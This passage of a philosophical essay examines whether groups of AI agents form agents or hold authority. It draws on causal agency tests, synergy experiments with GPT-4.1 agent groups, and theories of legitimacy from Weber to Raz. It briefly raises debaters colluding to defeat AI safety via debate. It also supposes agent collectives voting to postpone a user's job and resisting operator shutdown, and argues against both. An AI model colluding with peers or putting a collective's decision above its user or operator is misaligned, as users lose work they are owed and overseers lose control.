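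Such a guarantee would be useful in AI safety via debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. The method could fail if the debaters colluded, and Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like theirs might help rule this out. But it is hard to decide what counts as a mechanism. A language model's weights don't change during a debate, so we could say that each debater has a fixed mechanism and that the other's messages are only inputs. The theorem would then imply that the two can't form a non-trivial agent. But we could also say that a debater adopts a new policy when it reads that the judge's habits have changed, and then the theorem wouldn't apply.

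*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the definition behind Kenton and colleagues' method for finding agents leaves open which variables are mechanisms. A researcher can therefore draw essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and the method will find an agent in one drawing but not the other. Until somebody can justify one of the drawings, the theorem offers little assurance about language models.

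### Five countries and a thousand citizens

Jørgensen and colleagues tried out their approach on a simulated world of five countries with 1,000 citizens between them. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point, but suffer from the world total. Citizen $i$ of country $c$ has the utility

$$U_{ci} = a_{ci}\,q_c - b_{ci}\,q_c^2 - d_{ci}\,Q_W^2,$$

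where $q_c$ is the country's pollution and $Q_W$ is the world's. The simulation then reduces the citizens' taste for pollution, $a_{ci}$, by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might, and works out where the five votes settle.

The high-level model has five agents instead of a thousand citizens. Each country has a utility of the same form, with parameters $A_c$, $B_c$ and $D_c$, and its best response is

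$$q_c = \frac{A_c}{2B_c} - \frac{D_c}{B_c}\,Q_W.$$

It therefore pollutes less when the world total is higher. Jørgensen and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,000 examples to translate changes in the citizens' tastes into changes in the countries' tastes. They then tested the model on 500 new changes and compared it with a baseline that always predicted the pollution levels from before any change. The errors below are summed across the five countries and averaged over the tests.

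| Voting rule | Reduction in error | Baseline error | Error with countries as agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 95.0% | 1.254 | 0.062 |
| Median | 88.6% | 1.248 | 0.142 |
| Random dictator | −9.3% | 4.645 | 5.077 |

Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting, citizens report their utilities, and payments make honest reporting their best strategy. The country then chooses the level with the highest total utility. Because that total has the same form as an individual's utility, the country is exactly an agent by construction. The remaining error comes from the network's imperfect learning. The result for median voting, where the middle vote wins, is more informative because no formula guarantees that result.

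Under the random dictator rule, one citizen drawn by lot decides for each country. On each draw the country acts as one agent, because it does what the dictator wants. But the next draw brings a dictator with different tastes, so no fixed utility describes the country for long. The model can't predict who will be drawn, and its predictions were 9.3% worse than the baseline's.

This test of agency is weaker than it appears. Rearranging the formula for a country's best response shows that, for any five pollution levels, some set of tastes would make those levels the countries' best responses. A flexible enough translation can therefore fit any voting rule, however senseless, whose outcome depends only on the citizens' tastes. The random dictator stands out mainly because its outcome also depends on chance. A stricter test would let each country's tastes depend only on its own citizens, so that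 the model had to predict how the country reacts to changes abroad. A tougher baseline would also help, such as a network that predicts pollution directly without treating countries as agents.

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks face a more general version of this problem. They often claim that a network carries out some algorithm because changes to the network have the effects they would expect if it did. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the translation between them can be arbitrarily complex. In one experiment, they perfectly matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for a grammatical task.

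Jørgensen and colleagues think the particular case, rather than the definition, should limit the translation. That is reasonable, but it makes the claim "this group is a collective agent" incomplete without the variables and the translation. The group probably does behave like an agent if a simple translation works, but if only a very elaborate one does, the goals may come from the translation.

### Information that no member carries alone

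Riedl's test starts from a different idea, which we can explain with two random bits, $X_1$ and $X_2$. In this example, the system's next state, $Y$, is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same, a rule called exclusive-or.

| $X_1$ | $X_2$ | Next state $Y$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If you know only that $X_1$ is 0, the next state is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Knowing only $X_2$ is no better. But if you know both, you know the next state for certain. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how many bits of uncertainty about one thing we remove by learning another, so

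$$I(X_1;Y)=0,\qquad I(X_2;Y)=0,\qquad I(X_1,X_2;Y)=1.$$

The whole bit is synergy, meaning information about a system's future that its parts carry jointly and that no part carries alone. Parts can also carry the same information, as two clocks do when they show the same time, and this is called redundancy. Or one part can have information that the other lacks, which makes it unique. Partial information decomposition divides what two parts tell us about an outcome into these components:

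$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = \text{redundant} + \text{unique}_1 + \text{unique}_2 + \text{synergistic}.$$

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, say that a system has an emergent feature exactly when its parts carry synergy about its future. In the example, the feature is whether the bits differ. They call it downward causation when a feature of the whole determines what one part does next. With purely observational data, though, this "causation" means only that the feature helps to predict what the part does. Emergence also depends on how we divide up the system. If we treat the two bits as a single part with four states, there is no synergy, because there are no longer two parts to combine.

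### Ten agents and a hidden number

Riedl had groups of ten agents play a guessing game. Each agent chose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They couldn't see one another's guesses and didn't know how many others were playing.

Identical agents do badly when their guesses must add up to a target. If the target is 137, ten guesses of 13 total 130 and ten guesses of 14 total 140, so agents that all follow the same rule can alternate between too low and too high indefinitely. To succeed, they have to make different guesses, such as three guesses of 13 and seven of 14.

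The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, agents got the rules and advice to keep guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. In the persona condition, each agent also had a character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. In the third condition, agents had personas and were told to think about what others might guess and adjust their own guesses to complement the group.

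One of Riedl's measures takes two agents at a time and estimates how much synergy their current guesses carry about their next guesses. Another looks at the whole group. If $V_t$ is the group's error in round $t$ and $X_{k,t}$ is agent $k$'s guess, relative to an equal share of the target, the score is

$$I(V_t;V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{10} I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1}).$$

A positive score means the group's error predicts its next error better than the members' separate contributions added together. A negative score doesn't rule out synergy, because if all ten agents carry the same information, the formula subtracts it ten times. Riedl compared both measures with their values in shuffled data, since shuffling would remove any coordination over time.

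Taken together, the groups showed more synergy than the shuffled data on both measures. The evidence for individual groups was much less clear. The pairwise measure found significant synergy in 37% of plain groups, 44% of persona groups and 18% of groups told to think about others. The whole-group measure found it in only about 3.5% of groups, fewer than the 5% we would expect by chance. So the experiment supports the claim that there was synergy across the groups overall, but doesn't show which groups had it.

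The groups told to think about others differed mainly in their alignment. In those groups, the guesses of any three agents tended to help predict the group's next error, while in the other conditions they didn't. However, a third agent's guesses added almost nothing to what the best pair's provided, so much of this information was redundant. The agents also kept to distinct roles more often, with some consistently guessing higher than others. Riedl concludes that prompts can turn an aggregate into an integrated collective. That seems fair as a claim about prompts, but the roles did not arise spontaneously, because the instruction had asked the agents to consider one another's roles.

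Thinking about others didn't make the groups significantly more successful. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014). Riedl explains that agents need to contribute different things while working towards the same total. Thinking about others may also have helped by increasing synergy, but this effect fell just short of significance (p = 0.053).

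Some of the findings depend on how the data are analysed. The games were short, so Riedl sorted the guesses into only two classes, high and low. With three classes, the pairwise measure gave opposite results depending on the correction. After Riedl removed steady trends over time, the plain and persona groups showed synergy and the groups told to think about others did not. When Riedl instead subtracted the behaviour of simple programs that always guess the midpoint, only the groups told to think about others showed it. Riedl prefers this second correction because it removes more of what agents would do without any coordination, but the reversal shows that the measurement is fragile.

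Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Groups of the small Llama 3.1 8B solved the game at most 14% of the time and mostly swung between too high and too low. The three larger models succeeded in 51–75% of games, depending on the model and condition. One of them, Qwen3, often got stuck while reasoning. It would work out that 8 had been too low and 9 too high, then reread the instructions without taking into account that the other agents had changed their guesses. Riedl had to tell it to repeat its last guess if it reconsidered more than once. Newer models may well avoid this problem, so the success rates are more likely to become outdated than the method.

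### Disputes over measuring emergence

AI researchers may call a result emergent because a team outperforms its members, or because a model shows a skill that nobody can trace to its components. Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that we can't compare or properly dispute such claims without a common standard. They propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task.

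*Superminds Test* (2026) uses a rival standard based on performance. It defines collective intelligence as a group's ability to do better than its best member could alone, without a hierarchy or protocol fixed in advance. The two standards can give different results. A single agent that guessed the total directly could find any number from 0 to 500 in at most nine rounds by halving the range each time. Riedl's groups had no realistic chance of beating that, and Riedl didn't set out to show that they could. The groups may have had synergy, but a single agent would have been better for this task. A group might also beat its best member only because the members' errors cancel out, which is a reason to measure more than performance.

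People who agree to measure synergy may still get different amounts. Suppose an alarm sounds only if two fair coins both land heads. Each coin alone gives 0.31 bits of information about the alarm, and both together give 0.81. A common method takes the smaller of the two individual amounts as the redundancy, which leaves 0.50 bits of synergy. Riedl and Rosas also describe a method that measures how much we could reveal about the alarm without revealing anything about either coin on its own, which gives 0.31 bits of synergy for the same coins. They accept that no method is best for every purpose, and that some properties people want in a method are incompatible.

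Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory doesn't specify what to treat as the parts, which outcome to look at or how far ahead to predict. They recommend that researchers state these choices, try alternatives and check whether shared cues or biased estimates could explain the result. A complete decomposition is impractical for six or more parts, which is why Riedl examined pairs and triplets in groups of ten. Finding synergy in observed behaviour doesn't show what produced it, so researchers have to intervene to identify the cause, as Riedl did by assigning the prompts at random.

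An older theory, which Erik Hoel and others introduced in 2013, tests for emergence by comparing detailed and coarse descriptions of the same system. Imagine a cat that is either locked in the cellar or wandering among three rooms upstairs. If it is upstairs, it is equally likely to be in any of those three rooms a minute later. If we start the cat in each of the four rooms equally often, knowing its room gives us 0.81 bits of information about its room a minute later. If we start it upstairs and in the cellar equally often, knowing its floor gives us 1 bit about its floor a minute later. By Hoel's measure, the coarse description captures more of the system's causal workings than the detailed one.

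But the gain in this example comes entirely from starting the cat in the cellar half the time instead of a quarter of the time, so we have arguably found a more convenient description and not a new causal power. According to the survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), the philosopher Dewhurst drew a similar conclusion about the theory. The survey also notes that some ways of grouping states produce ambiguous results. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) defends the idea, reporting that the effect appears with many measures of causation and depends relatively little on how one chooses the starting states. Hoel's later *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) accepts that the original measure was unsatisfactory and that most ways of grouping a system's states describe it poorly.

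### Synergy, goals and authority

The exclusive-or rule has no goals, but it produces as much synergy as a one-bit outcome allows. Riedl likewise warns against treating synergy as a sign of sophisticated cognition, since it also arises in simple systems such as models of contagion. Conversely, a group agent may show little synergy. If everyone in a firm works from the same sales forecast, much of what they know is redundant, but the firm may still raise and lower its prices just as a profit-maximiser would.

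Jørgensen and colleagues' test is more relevant to whether a group has goals, but it is harder to carry out because we have to change the group's circumstances in many ways and compare its responses with those of a single agent. Their models describe the policies that members settle into, so they don't capture a group that is still learning or that keeps cycling through strategies. Groups of language-model agents often work on short tasks and may finish before their behaviour settles. Jørgensen and colleagues discuss groups of language-model agents only as a future application.

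Neither test shows whether a collective has authority. Suppose median voting makes one of the five countries behave exactly like a single agent with a moderate preference for pollution. A formula that predicts the country's pollution still doesn't give a citizen who wanted a stricter limit a reason to respect the one that won. The simulation also doesn't show that citizens would obey the limit, because the program sets pollution to the winning level once they have voted.

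## Authority that is obeyed and authority that is legitimate

A pollution limit would have de facto authority if nearly all of a country's citizens kept to it when they could have ignored it. Their obedience wouldn't show that they should obey, because people can obey out of fear or habit, or by mistake.

### Belief, habit and rules

The sociologist Max Weber called a regime legitimate when the people under it believe that it has a right to rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), he thought people may believe this because the regime is old, because they have faith in its leaders, or because it follows the law. Weber cared about such beliefs because they make a regime more stable than self-interest or habit can. They do so whether or not they are true. For example, subjects may obey a king more faithfully because they wrongly think his touch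 cures disease.

The political theorist David Beetham objected that power is legitimate only if one can justify it by the standards people hold. Suppose a firm's staff think promotion should go by merit and wrongly believe that it does, while the owner quietly promotes his cousins. Weber would count the owner's rule as legitimate and Beetham would not. But Beetham still takes the staff's standards as given, so the owner's rule would pass his test if they all thought the cousins should come first.

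Philosophers mostly ask whether a regime has the right it claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) warns that writers in other fields often say "legitimate authority" where philosophers would say "de facto authority". If a researcher reports that AI agents regard a coordinator as legitimate, the finding may be only about the agents' beliefs.

The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin tried to explain law without appealing to any belief in rightful rule. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism*, he held that law is what a sovereign commands, and that the sovereign is whoever is habitually obeyed by most people and habitually obeys nobody else. H. L. A. Hart objected in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that this makes a legal system much like an armed robber. As EBSCO's *The Concept of Law by H. L. A. Hart* summarises the point, the robber's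 victim is obliged to hand over the money but has no obligation to do so.

Hart thought Austin had left out the internal point of view, from which members of a group use a rule as a standard for judging their own and others' behavior. If most people in an office eat lunch at noon but nobody objects when a colleague eats at two, lunch at noon is only a habit. Washing cups is a rule if people complain when she leaves dirty ones in the sink, think the complaint fair and expect her to accept it.

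Groups of AI agents can seem to meet this description. If agents that share a code repository all name their files the same way, they may just have the habit from training. If they also correct an agent that names a file differently, and that agent apologises and renames it, that is better evidence of a rule. But a language model can produce reprimands and apologies as readily as promises, so an experimenter could check whether the agents that reprimand others also correct their own files when no other agent will see them.

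Members may wholeheartedly accept a rule that they ought to drop. On Hart's account, they can accept it out of tradition or long-term self-interest, without thinking it morally right. For example, the members of a golf club that bars women may sincerely criticize one another for bringing women in.

### Raz's account of authority as a service

The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that authority "removes the decision from one person to another" (quoted in Owens, *What Is the Problem with Authority?*). To explain why anyone should let another person decide for them, Raz says that a legitimate authority does its subjects a service.

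Raz's service conception of authority begins with the *dependence thesis*, that directives should be based on reasons that already apply to the subjects. For example, people already have reason to pay a fair share towards the common good, and a tax authority should base its directives on that reason. Under the *normal justification thesis*, A's authority over B is normally justified if B is likely to comply better with the reasons that apply to B by accepting A's directives as binding and trying to follow them than by trying to follow those reasons directly. According to the *pre-emption thesis*, a directive from such an authority replaces some of B's other reasons instead of being weighed alongside them.

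A pre-emptive reason therefore combines a reason to do the act because the authority has directed it, whatever the act is, with a reason not to act on certain considerations for or against it. Raz adds an independence condition, which restricts legitimate authority to matters where getting things right is more important than deciding for oneself. Alf, for example, should choose his own friends even if a team of government psychologists might pick better ones for him.

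Suppose ten AI agents each need to run a job on a shared test server that has ten free slots before noon. If two jobs land in the same slot, both fail, and the agents can't see one another's plans. If they all pick at random, each agent has a $0.9^9$, or about 39%, chance of getting a slot to itself. If a scheduler assigns each agent a different slot and everyone follows the schedule, every job runs. Each agent already had reason to finish its own job without wrecking the others, and it does better on both counts by treating the schedule as binding, so the scheduler passes Raz's test.

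The schedule passes only because the agents obey it. If the other nine ignored it and picked at random, an agent that kept to its assigned slot would again have a 39% chance of success. If seven of them followed it and two picked at random, the chance would be 81%. So obedience can help to justify an authority whose job is to coordinate, but it isn't enough alone, since ten agents that followed a schedule with everyone in slot 1 would all fail. Raz treats legitimate authority as a special case of effective authority, so on his account a police officer whom every driver ignores lacks legitimate authority, whatever the law says.

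The schedule also shows why a directive should displace reasons. Suppose an agent has told the scheduler that its job is urgent, and still gets slot 7. If it then moves to slot 3 because the job is urgent, it counts the urgency twice and probably wrecks someone else's job. It should leave that judgment to the scheduler. But a directive doesn't displace every reason. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a manager's instruction displaces an employee's view that another task would be more efficient, but perhaps not the fact that the task is dangerous or immoral. Likewise, an agent that finds its job will erase a customer's records can't ignore that just because the scheduler told it to run in slot 7.

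The same scheduler also tells agents which faults in their code to repair first, ranking them by file length. One agent has read its code and knows that a fault in a very short file crashes the program every hour. It would do worse by following the ranking, so the ranking doesn't bind it, although the scheduler's slot assignment does. A new agent that hasn't read the code might do better by following the ranking than by guessing, in which case the ranking would bind it. Raz thinks an authority can bind some agents on some matters and not others, so he doubts that states have all the authority they claim.

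Critics object that it can't be rational to ignore relevant facts. To know when a directive is mistaken, an agent would have to think each case through, which the directive was supposed to make unnecessary. Raz answers that subjects should override only clear mistakes, such as being assigned a slot on a server that is switched off. Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions the scheduler is right 90% of the time and the agent 70%, with independent errors. They disagree on 34% of questions, and the scheduler is right in about four-fifths of those. An agent that overrides the scheduler whenever they disagree lowers its accuracy from 90% to 70%. Overriding helps only if the agent can identify disagreements in which it is probably right.

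Subjects must also be able to know that an authority is legitimate. In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani takes this to mean that they can form reliable beliefs about its legitimacy, and thinks the condition creates difficulties for the whole account. The condition is hard to meet on a shared channel where any agent can post "the scheduler has moved you to slot 9". An agent would need a way to check who sent the message and a record of how well the scheduler performs.

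Raz's theory requires subjects to whom reasons apply. An AI agent's assigned task sets at least a standard for judging how well the agent does. It is much less clear whether the agent has reasons in a fuller sense, and the worked cases assume only the standard.

### Darwall's objection

Stephen Darwall, another philosopher, argues that someone doesn't gain authority over you just because you would do better by following their instructions. Suppose a man would provide better for his retirement by following a financial expert's instructions. He might be foolish to ignore her, but he wouldn't be answerable to her for it, and she would have no standing to demand that he comply. Yet she seems to meet the condition for authority set by the normal justification thesis.

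Raz agreed that the expert has no practical authority but denied that she meets the thesis. McBride (2011) reconstructs his reply in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*. The expert knows which pension fund is best, so she is an authority on what to believe, and her client should believe her. Once he does, he knows as much about the choice as she does, and treating her words as an order no longer helps him choose better. Raz made an exception for directives that coordinate people or fix an indeterminate boundary, because the right thing to do in those cases depends on the directive having been given.

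This works well for the scheduler. Its forecast that memory will run out at eleven is expert advice, and an agent that believes the forecast can plan for itself. Its assignment of slot 7 is different, because slot 7 became the right slot for this agent only when the scheduler assigned it.

Raz also replied that someone can have a duty to follow directives without anyone having a right to their obedience. Darwall thinks the duty always comes with such a right, since having a duty means that somebody can hold you to it. He seems to have a point about the schedule, but the one entitled to hold agents to it need not be the scheduler. When an agent takes another's slot, the complaint belongs to whoever needed the job that failed, not to the scheduler, which has lost nothing. *The Role of Authority* argues more broadly that the ability to serve a function never establishes authority by itself,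 and that we have to justify the practices in which people hold roles such as chef, teacher or parent. For the server, this would mean asking whether the operator had good reason to let one program direct the others.

Thomas Christiano, who co-wrote the encyclopedia's entry on authority, raises the worry with a more troubling case. The Nazis ask George, who opposes them, to run a chemical weapons factory. He accepts because he will run it worse than anyone else they could find. Following their orders lets him slow weapons production, so he complies better with his own reasons, and Raz's thesis seems to imply that the Nazis have authority over him. N. P. Adams suggests that a legitimate authority must also be trustworthy and recognise the responsibility that comes with changing other people's duties. This condition correctly denies the Nazis authority over George, but it goes beyond the normal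 justification thesis, so Darwall could fairly claim that service alone was not enough. An AI agent that stayed in a harmful collective to slow it down would be in George's position, with good reason to follow some orders from a group that had no right to give them.

### Consent, votes and refusal

Consent theories start from each person's right not to have others impose duties on them. John Locke and, more recently, A. John Simmons hold that only the person's own consent can waive this right. Consent works much like a promise, so it easily explains where the duty to obey comes from. But hardly anyone has consented to a state. Locke appealed to tacit consent, which people might give by staying in a country and enjoying its benefits. David Hume replied that a man who was carried onto a ship by others, and can leave only by jumping into the sea, doesn't accept the captain's authority by staying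 aboard.

Simmons therefore sets conditions for tacit consent. Everyone must understand the act as consent, it must be clear how and when to perform it, performing it must not be difficult, and the consequences of refusing must not be too severe. An AI agent that finds house rules in its instructions and has no way to drop the task resembles Hume's passenger. If it has the option to decline but agrees, we would want to know whether training had left it able to refuse. An agent that works for someone can also consent only on matters that person has left to it, just as a clerk can agree to share the office printer but can't sign away the firm's money.

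It is harder to tell when silence counts as consent. At a board meeting, the chair may propose a date and take silence as agreement. The legal scholar Lea Brilmayer imagines a window washer who swings in and makes the same proposal. Nobody would say that the board had consented, because a window washer has no right to ask. An agent that posts "unless anyone objects within the hour, we adopt this rule" seems a lot like the window washer. According to the encyclopedia, however, anyone may make the first proposal where no authority exists yet, provided people can object without fear. So silence on a message board might bind the agents there, if they had all read the post and understood what saying nothing would mean.

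Democratic accounts of authority suit people who disagree but have to live under one set of rules. Christiano argues that a fair vote publicly gives each member's interests and opinions equal weight, so a member who loses and then disobeys puts her judgment above everyone else's and treats them as less than equals. Her duty to obey doesn't depend on whether the decision was good, although a majority that destroys some members' basic equality loses its authority. David Estlund puts more weight on good decisions. In his view, a democratic procedure has authority partly because it does better than chance at finding the right answer, and because people could accept that claim from any qualified point of view.

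Both accounts set conditions that are hard for a collective of AI agents to meet. Christiano's account requires members with interests that others must respect, and it is unsettled whether AI agents have such interests. Even if they do, someone has to decide how many voters there are. If every copy gets a vote, a user who starts a thousand copies of an agent would outvote nine hundred users who start one each, and those nine hundred could reasonably deny that the vote had treated them as equals. Estlund's account requires a procedure that tends to find the truth. If the copies make the same errors, a majority vote among them may be little more accurate than asking one of them.

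Raz's service conception of authority gives voting no special place. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, objects that it can't explain why democratic decisions would be sounder than others, or why they should bind anyone for reasons other than their usefulness. This is a serious gap in a theory of the state, but it hardly matters for a test server, because a schedule from one competent program serves the agents as well as one they voted for.

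Robert Paul Wolff rejected all of these justifications. "To claim authority is to claim the right to be obeyed," he wrote, and he took obeying to mean doing something because someone has told you to. Wolff held that each of us has a duty to judge right and wrong for ourselves. Anyone who obeys fails in that duty, even if they agreed beforehand to obey, so he concluded that no authority is legitimate. On this view, an agent may still use slot 7, as long as it does so because the slot is free.

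Raz answers that people who know their own limits can decide, on reflection, to follow a better judge, and that insisting on judging for oneself is sometimes immoral. Christiano answers that the dissenter's views already received due weight in the vote. Both answers are convincing about slots and traffic, but weaker for an order to do serious harm, where few of us would accept "they told me to" as an excuse from someone who could have checked. If AI agents are not moral agents, they can't have Wolff's duty of judgment, and the people who run them would have to do the judging.

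### Whether a directive needs an agent behind it

All these theories are easiest to apply where somebody commands. Leiter Reports' *On Raz's Claim that an Authoritative Directive Must be Someone's View* (2010) explains that Raz required a directive to express someone's view about what its subjects ought to do. He also held that subjects must be able to understand the directive without going back to the reasons it was meant to settle. On David Enoch's more demanding account of commanding, the authority must intend to give the subject a reason, communicate this intention, and intend the reason to depend on the subject's recognising the intention.

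In *The Nature of Authority*, Himma (2024) argues that authority can hold only between self-aware, rational beings, and only when a threat of sanctions backs the order. On this account, systems of norms are abstract objects, so they can't act or claim anything. Many AI agents would not qualify even as subjects, because Himma requires a subject to feel concern about outcomes, and simulated concern doesn't count. Someone who controlled a person's body through a microchip would also have no authority over that person. Himma compares this to typing commands into a computer. A program that kills any job outside its slot seems to exercise the same kind of control without authority.

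Himma analyses how people use the word "authority", but the requirement about sanctions seems too strict even as an account of that usage. Card players may ask a friend to settle their disputes and treat her rulings as binding, even though she couldn't punish anybody.

Custom is a better test of whether authority needs an author. If villagers have driven sheep across a field every spring for centuries, a court may uphold this as their right even though nobody ever enacted it. Coleman (1991), in *Rules and Social Facts*, points out that Hart allowed customary norms to be part of a community's law. Rabanos and Spaić (2026), in *The Death of the Legal Author*, think legislation doesn't need intention either. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, adopted an act that ChatGPT had written from a 49-word prompt. The councilman responsible revealed this only afterwards, because he thought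 the proposal would otherwise never have come to a vote.

The Brazilian case shows that a law can be drafted without intention, but not that it can be enacted without one, because the councillors voted to make that text law. Rabanos and Spaić themselves note that we identify the intention of a body with many members by the procedure it followed, not by a mental state. A collective of AI agents could meet that standard without our having to decide whether the agents have minds.

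Hart's rule of recognition is an in-between case. Officials use this rule to tell which other rules belong to their legal system, for instance that whatever Parliament enacts is law. *In Defense of Hart* quotes his description of it as specifying a feature that people take as a conclusive sign that a rule is one of the group's. No one has to enact the rule of recognition, since it exists in what judges and other officials do. Lisa Christensen Gee, then a law student, pointed out that it may still express the view of those officials. Leiter Reports accepts this but notes that the same problem arises for the norms that the rule identifies. If officials treat some norms as law because of their moral content, such a norm may be valid although it expresses nobody's view of what people should do.

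Agents could have a rule of recognition without a central body. Suppose they all treat the contents of a pinned file as binding and correct any agent that doesn't. A newcomer can then learn the rules by reading the file. But an entry in the file is a directive only if someone, or some procedure, put it there to tell the others what to do.

An order with no decision procedure can contain binding rules, but it can't issue directives. Suppose ten agents that share a server drift into using it in alphabetical order. Each does as well under this arrangement as it would under a schedule, so it has good reason to follow it. But when one of them has an urgent job, it has no decision procedure to appeal to. No one weighed the urgency in arriving at the alphabetical order, so the agent would not be counting a reason twice if it considered the urgency itself, and it has less cause to ignore it.

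The point also applies to agents that invoke what "the collective" wants, as some did on the message board of July 2026. If the group has voted, or has a practice that settles whose word counts, an agent can look up the answer. If not, the agent may infer what the collective wants by asking what would be best for everyone. Its conclusion may be good, but it rests entirely on the agent's own judgment, and there is no directive to defer to.

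### People outside the collective

Even if a collective has authority over its members, other people may owe it nothing. If the babysitters on a street agree to go home at ten, each may owe it to the others to do so. But parents who hired one of them until midnight didn't make that agreement and can still expect her to stay. She now has conflicting obligations, and should probably have asked the parents before she agreed.

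AI agents are in much the same position if they vote to put off a job that a user needs by noon. The user has not consented and had no vote. The delay also doesn't help her do what she has reason to do, so the collective has no authority over her on Raz's account either. If her instructions didn't allow the agent to postpone the job, its promise to the other agents doesn't allow it to do so.

Outsiders can have duties towards an authority they need not obey. Foreign powers, for example, should not interfere when a legitimate state governs its own people. That duty gives only weak support to the claim that an operator must leave a scheduler running or a message board open. People lose a great deal when someone destroys their state, and the operator, unlike a foreign power, is responsible for what runs on the server. The agents' case would be stronger if a shutdown harmed their own interests,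 but then the operator would have to respect those interests whether or not the agents had voted on anything.

Philosophers writing about AI and authority have mostly considered companies and governments that use automated systems to decide what people may see, say or receive. Their arguments also apply to anyone affected by a collective of AI agents. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) holds that justifying a decision doesn't show that the right people made it in the right way. Even if agents were right to put a hospital's job ahead of a user's report, the user can still ask who gave them the authority to make that choice. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) similarly argues that only those with authority within an institution should exercise power there, since otherwise a people can't govern itself.

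*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) cautions that philosophers' theories of legitimacy were developed mainly for states and fit automated decision systems badly. Some of their demands still apply. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes algorithmic rule without justifications, identifiable authors or any real chance of reconsideration as "governance by no one". If a patient loses her appointment because of a custom among booking agents, she needs someone who can tell her why and has the power to restore it, and there may be nobody among the agents who can do either.

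## How a collective's signals can be reasons for one agent

A group can give an agent reasons without having any authority over it. When everyone on a railway platform starts walking towards the footbridge, a passenger has some reason to follow, although nobody has told her to. The others may have heard an announcement that she missed. In other cases, she may benefit from doing what the others do, regardless of what they know. She may also have promised to join in, or the others may expect her to and think badly of her if she doesn't. These reasons are easy to confuse because they all lead to the same behaviour, but they stop applying under different conditions.

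### Showing, triggering and creating reasons

Enoch's *Reason-Giving and the Law* describes three ways to give someone a normative reason. Suppose Enoch is about to tell a colleague what he thinks of him, and a friend points out that the scene would badly affect their department. The friend has only shown Enoch a reason he already had, so Enoch calls this *purely epistemic* reason-giving. A grocer who raises the price of milk gives her customers a new reason to buy less of it. They already had a general reason to save money, and she has *triggered* it, whether or not she meant to. Requests seem to do more than trigger an existing reason. If Enoch asks you to read his mediocre draft on a topic that bores you, you have a new reason to read it because he asked. He calls this *robust* reason-giving, which he had already analysed in *Giving Practical Reasons* (2011).

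Robust reason-giving creates a new reason, but in Enoch's view only if you already have reason to do, within limits, what this person asks. That is why a complete stranger's request might give you no reason. A request is a special kind of trigger, which works as intended only if you act because the other person asked. If you read the draft just to stay on good terms with the head of department, who overheard the request, the request has worked only as an incentive.

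Enoch borrows a harsher case from David Estlund, in which a dictator's son orders you to do something and his father will brutalise innocent people if you don't. You have an excellent reason to do it, and the son intended to give you one, but his order matters only as a sign of danger, like a bystander's warning. Some philosophers reject Enoch's analysis and hold that requests and promises give reasons directly, without triggering a standing reason.

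A request, like a directive, has to come from someone. A trend, a tally or a shared habit can therefore show an agent a reason or trigger one, but it is not itself a request.

### Nine peers who disagree

An agent that is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions concludes that a file is safe to delete. Nine peers, each right 60% of the time, all say that it isn't. Assume that both answers were equally likely to begin with and that the agent's errors are independent of its peers' errors. If the peers are also independent of one another, the odds that they are right are

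$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{9}\times\frac{0.3}{0.7}\approx 38.4\times 0.43\approx 16.5,$$

which is a probability of 16.5/17.5, or about 94%. Each peer multiplies the odds by 1.5, because a peer is one and a half times as likely to say "unsafe" when the file is unsafe as when it is safe. The agent's own verdict pulls the other way, but it is only one verdict, so the agent should defer.

Now suppose the nine all relied on the same outdated index, so that they are right or wrong together. They then count as one peer, and the odds are

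$$\frac{0.6}{0.4}\times\frac{0.3}{0.7}\approx 0.64,$$

which is a probability of 0.64/1.64, or about 39%. The agent should trust its own judgment. If there were two independent sources behind the nine opinions, the probability would be 49%, and with three it would be 59%.

An agent will rarely know whether its peers share a source. Even a slight suspicion that they do makes a large difference when all nine agree, because nine independent peers of this quality would all agree only about 1% of the time, whereas nine that share a source always agree.

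| Chance, before they answer, that the nine share one source | Chance that their unanimous view is right |
|---|---|
| 0% | 94% |
| 1% | 62% |
| 10% | 42% |
| 100% | 39% |

Unanimity is therefore also some evidence that the peers are all repeating one source. If seven peers had said "unsafe" and two "safe", they could not all have been doing so, and the probability that the seven were right would be 76%. That split would be much better evidence than unanimity among nine peers if the agent were even slightly suspicious of them. Suspicion is reasonable when the peers are language models, which often make the same errors without any contact, or when they could read one another's answers. In the second case, an agent with access to the discussion should check who answered before seeing what the others had said.

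The percentages are averages over many questions. An agent that has just opened the file and found it empty shouldn't defer to peers who have seen only the file's name, even if those peers are independent. If the nine merely *want* to keep the file, that is evidence for keeping it only to the extent that their reasons are good.

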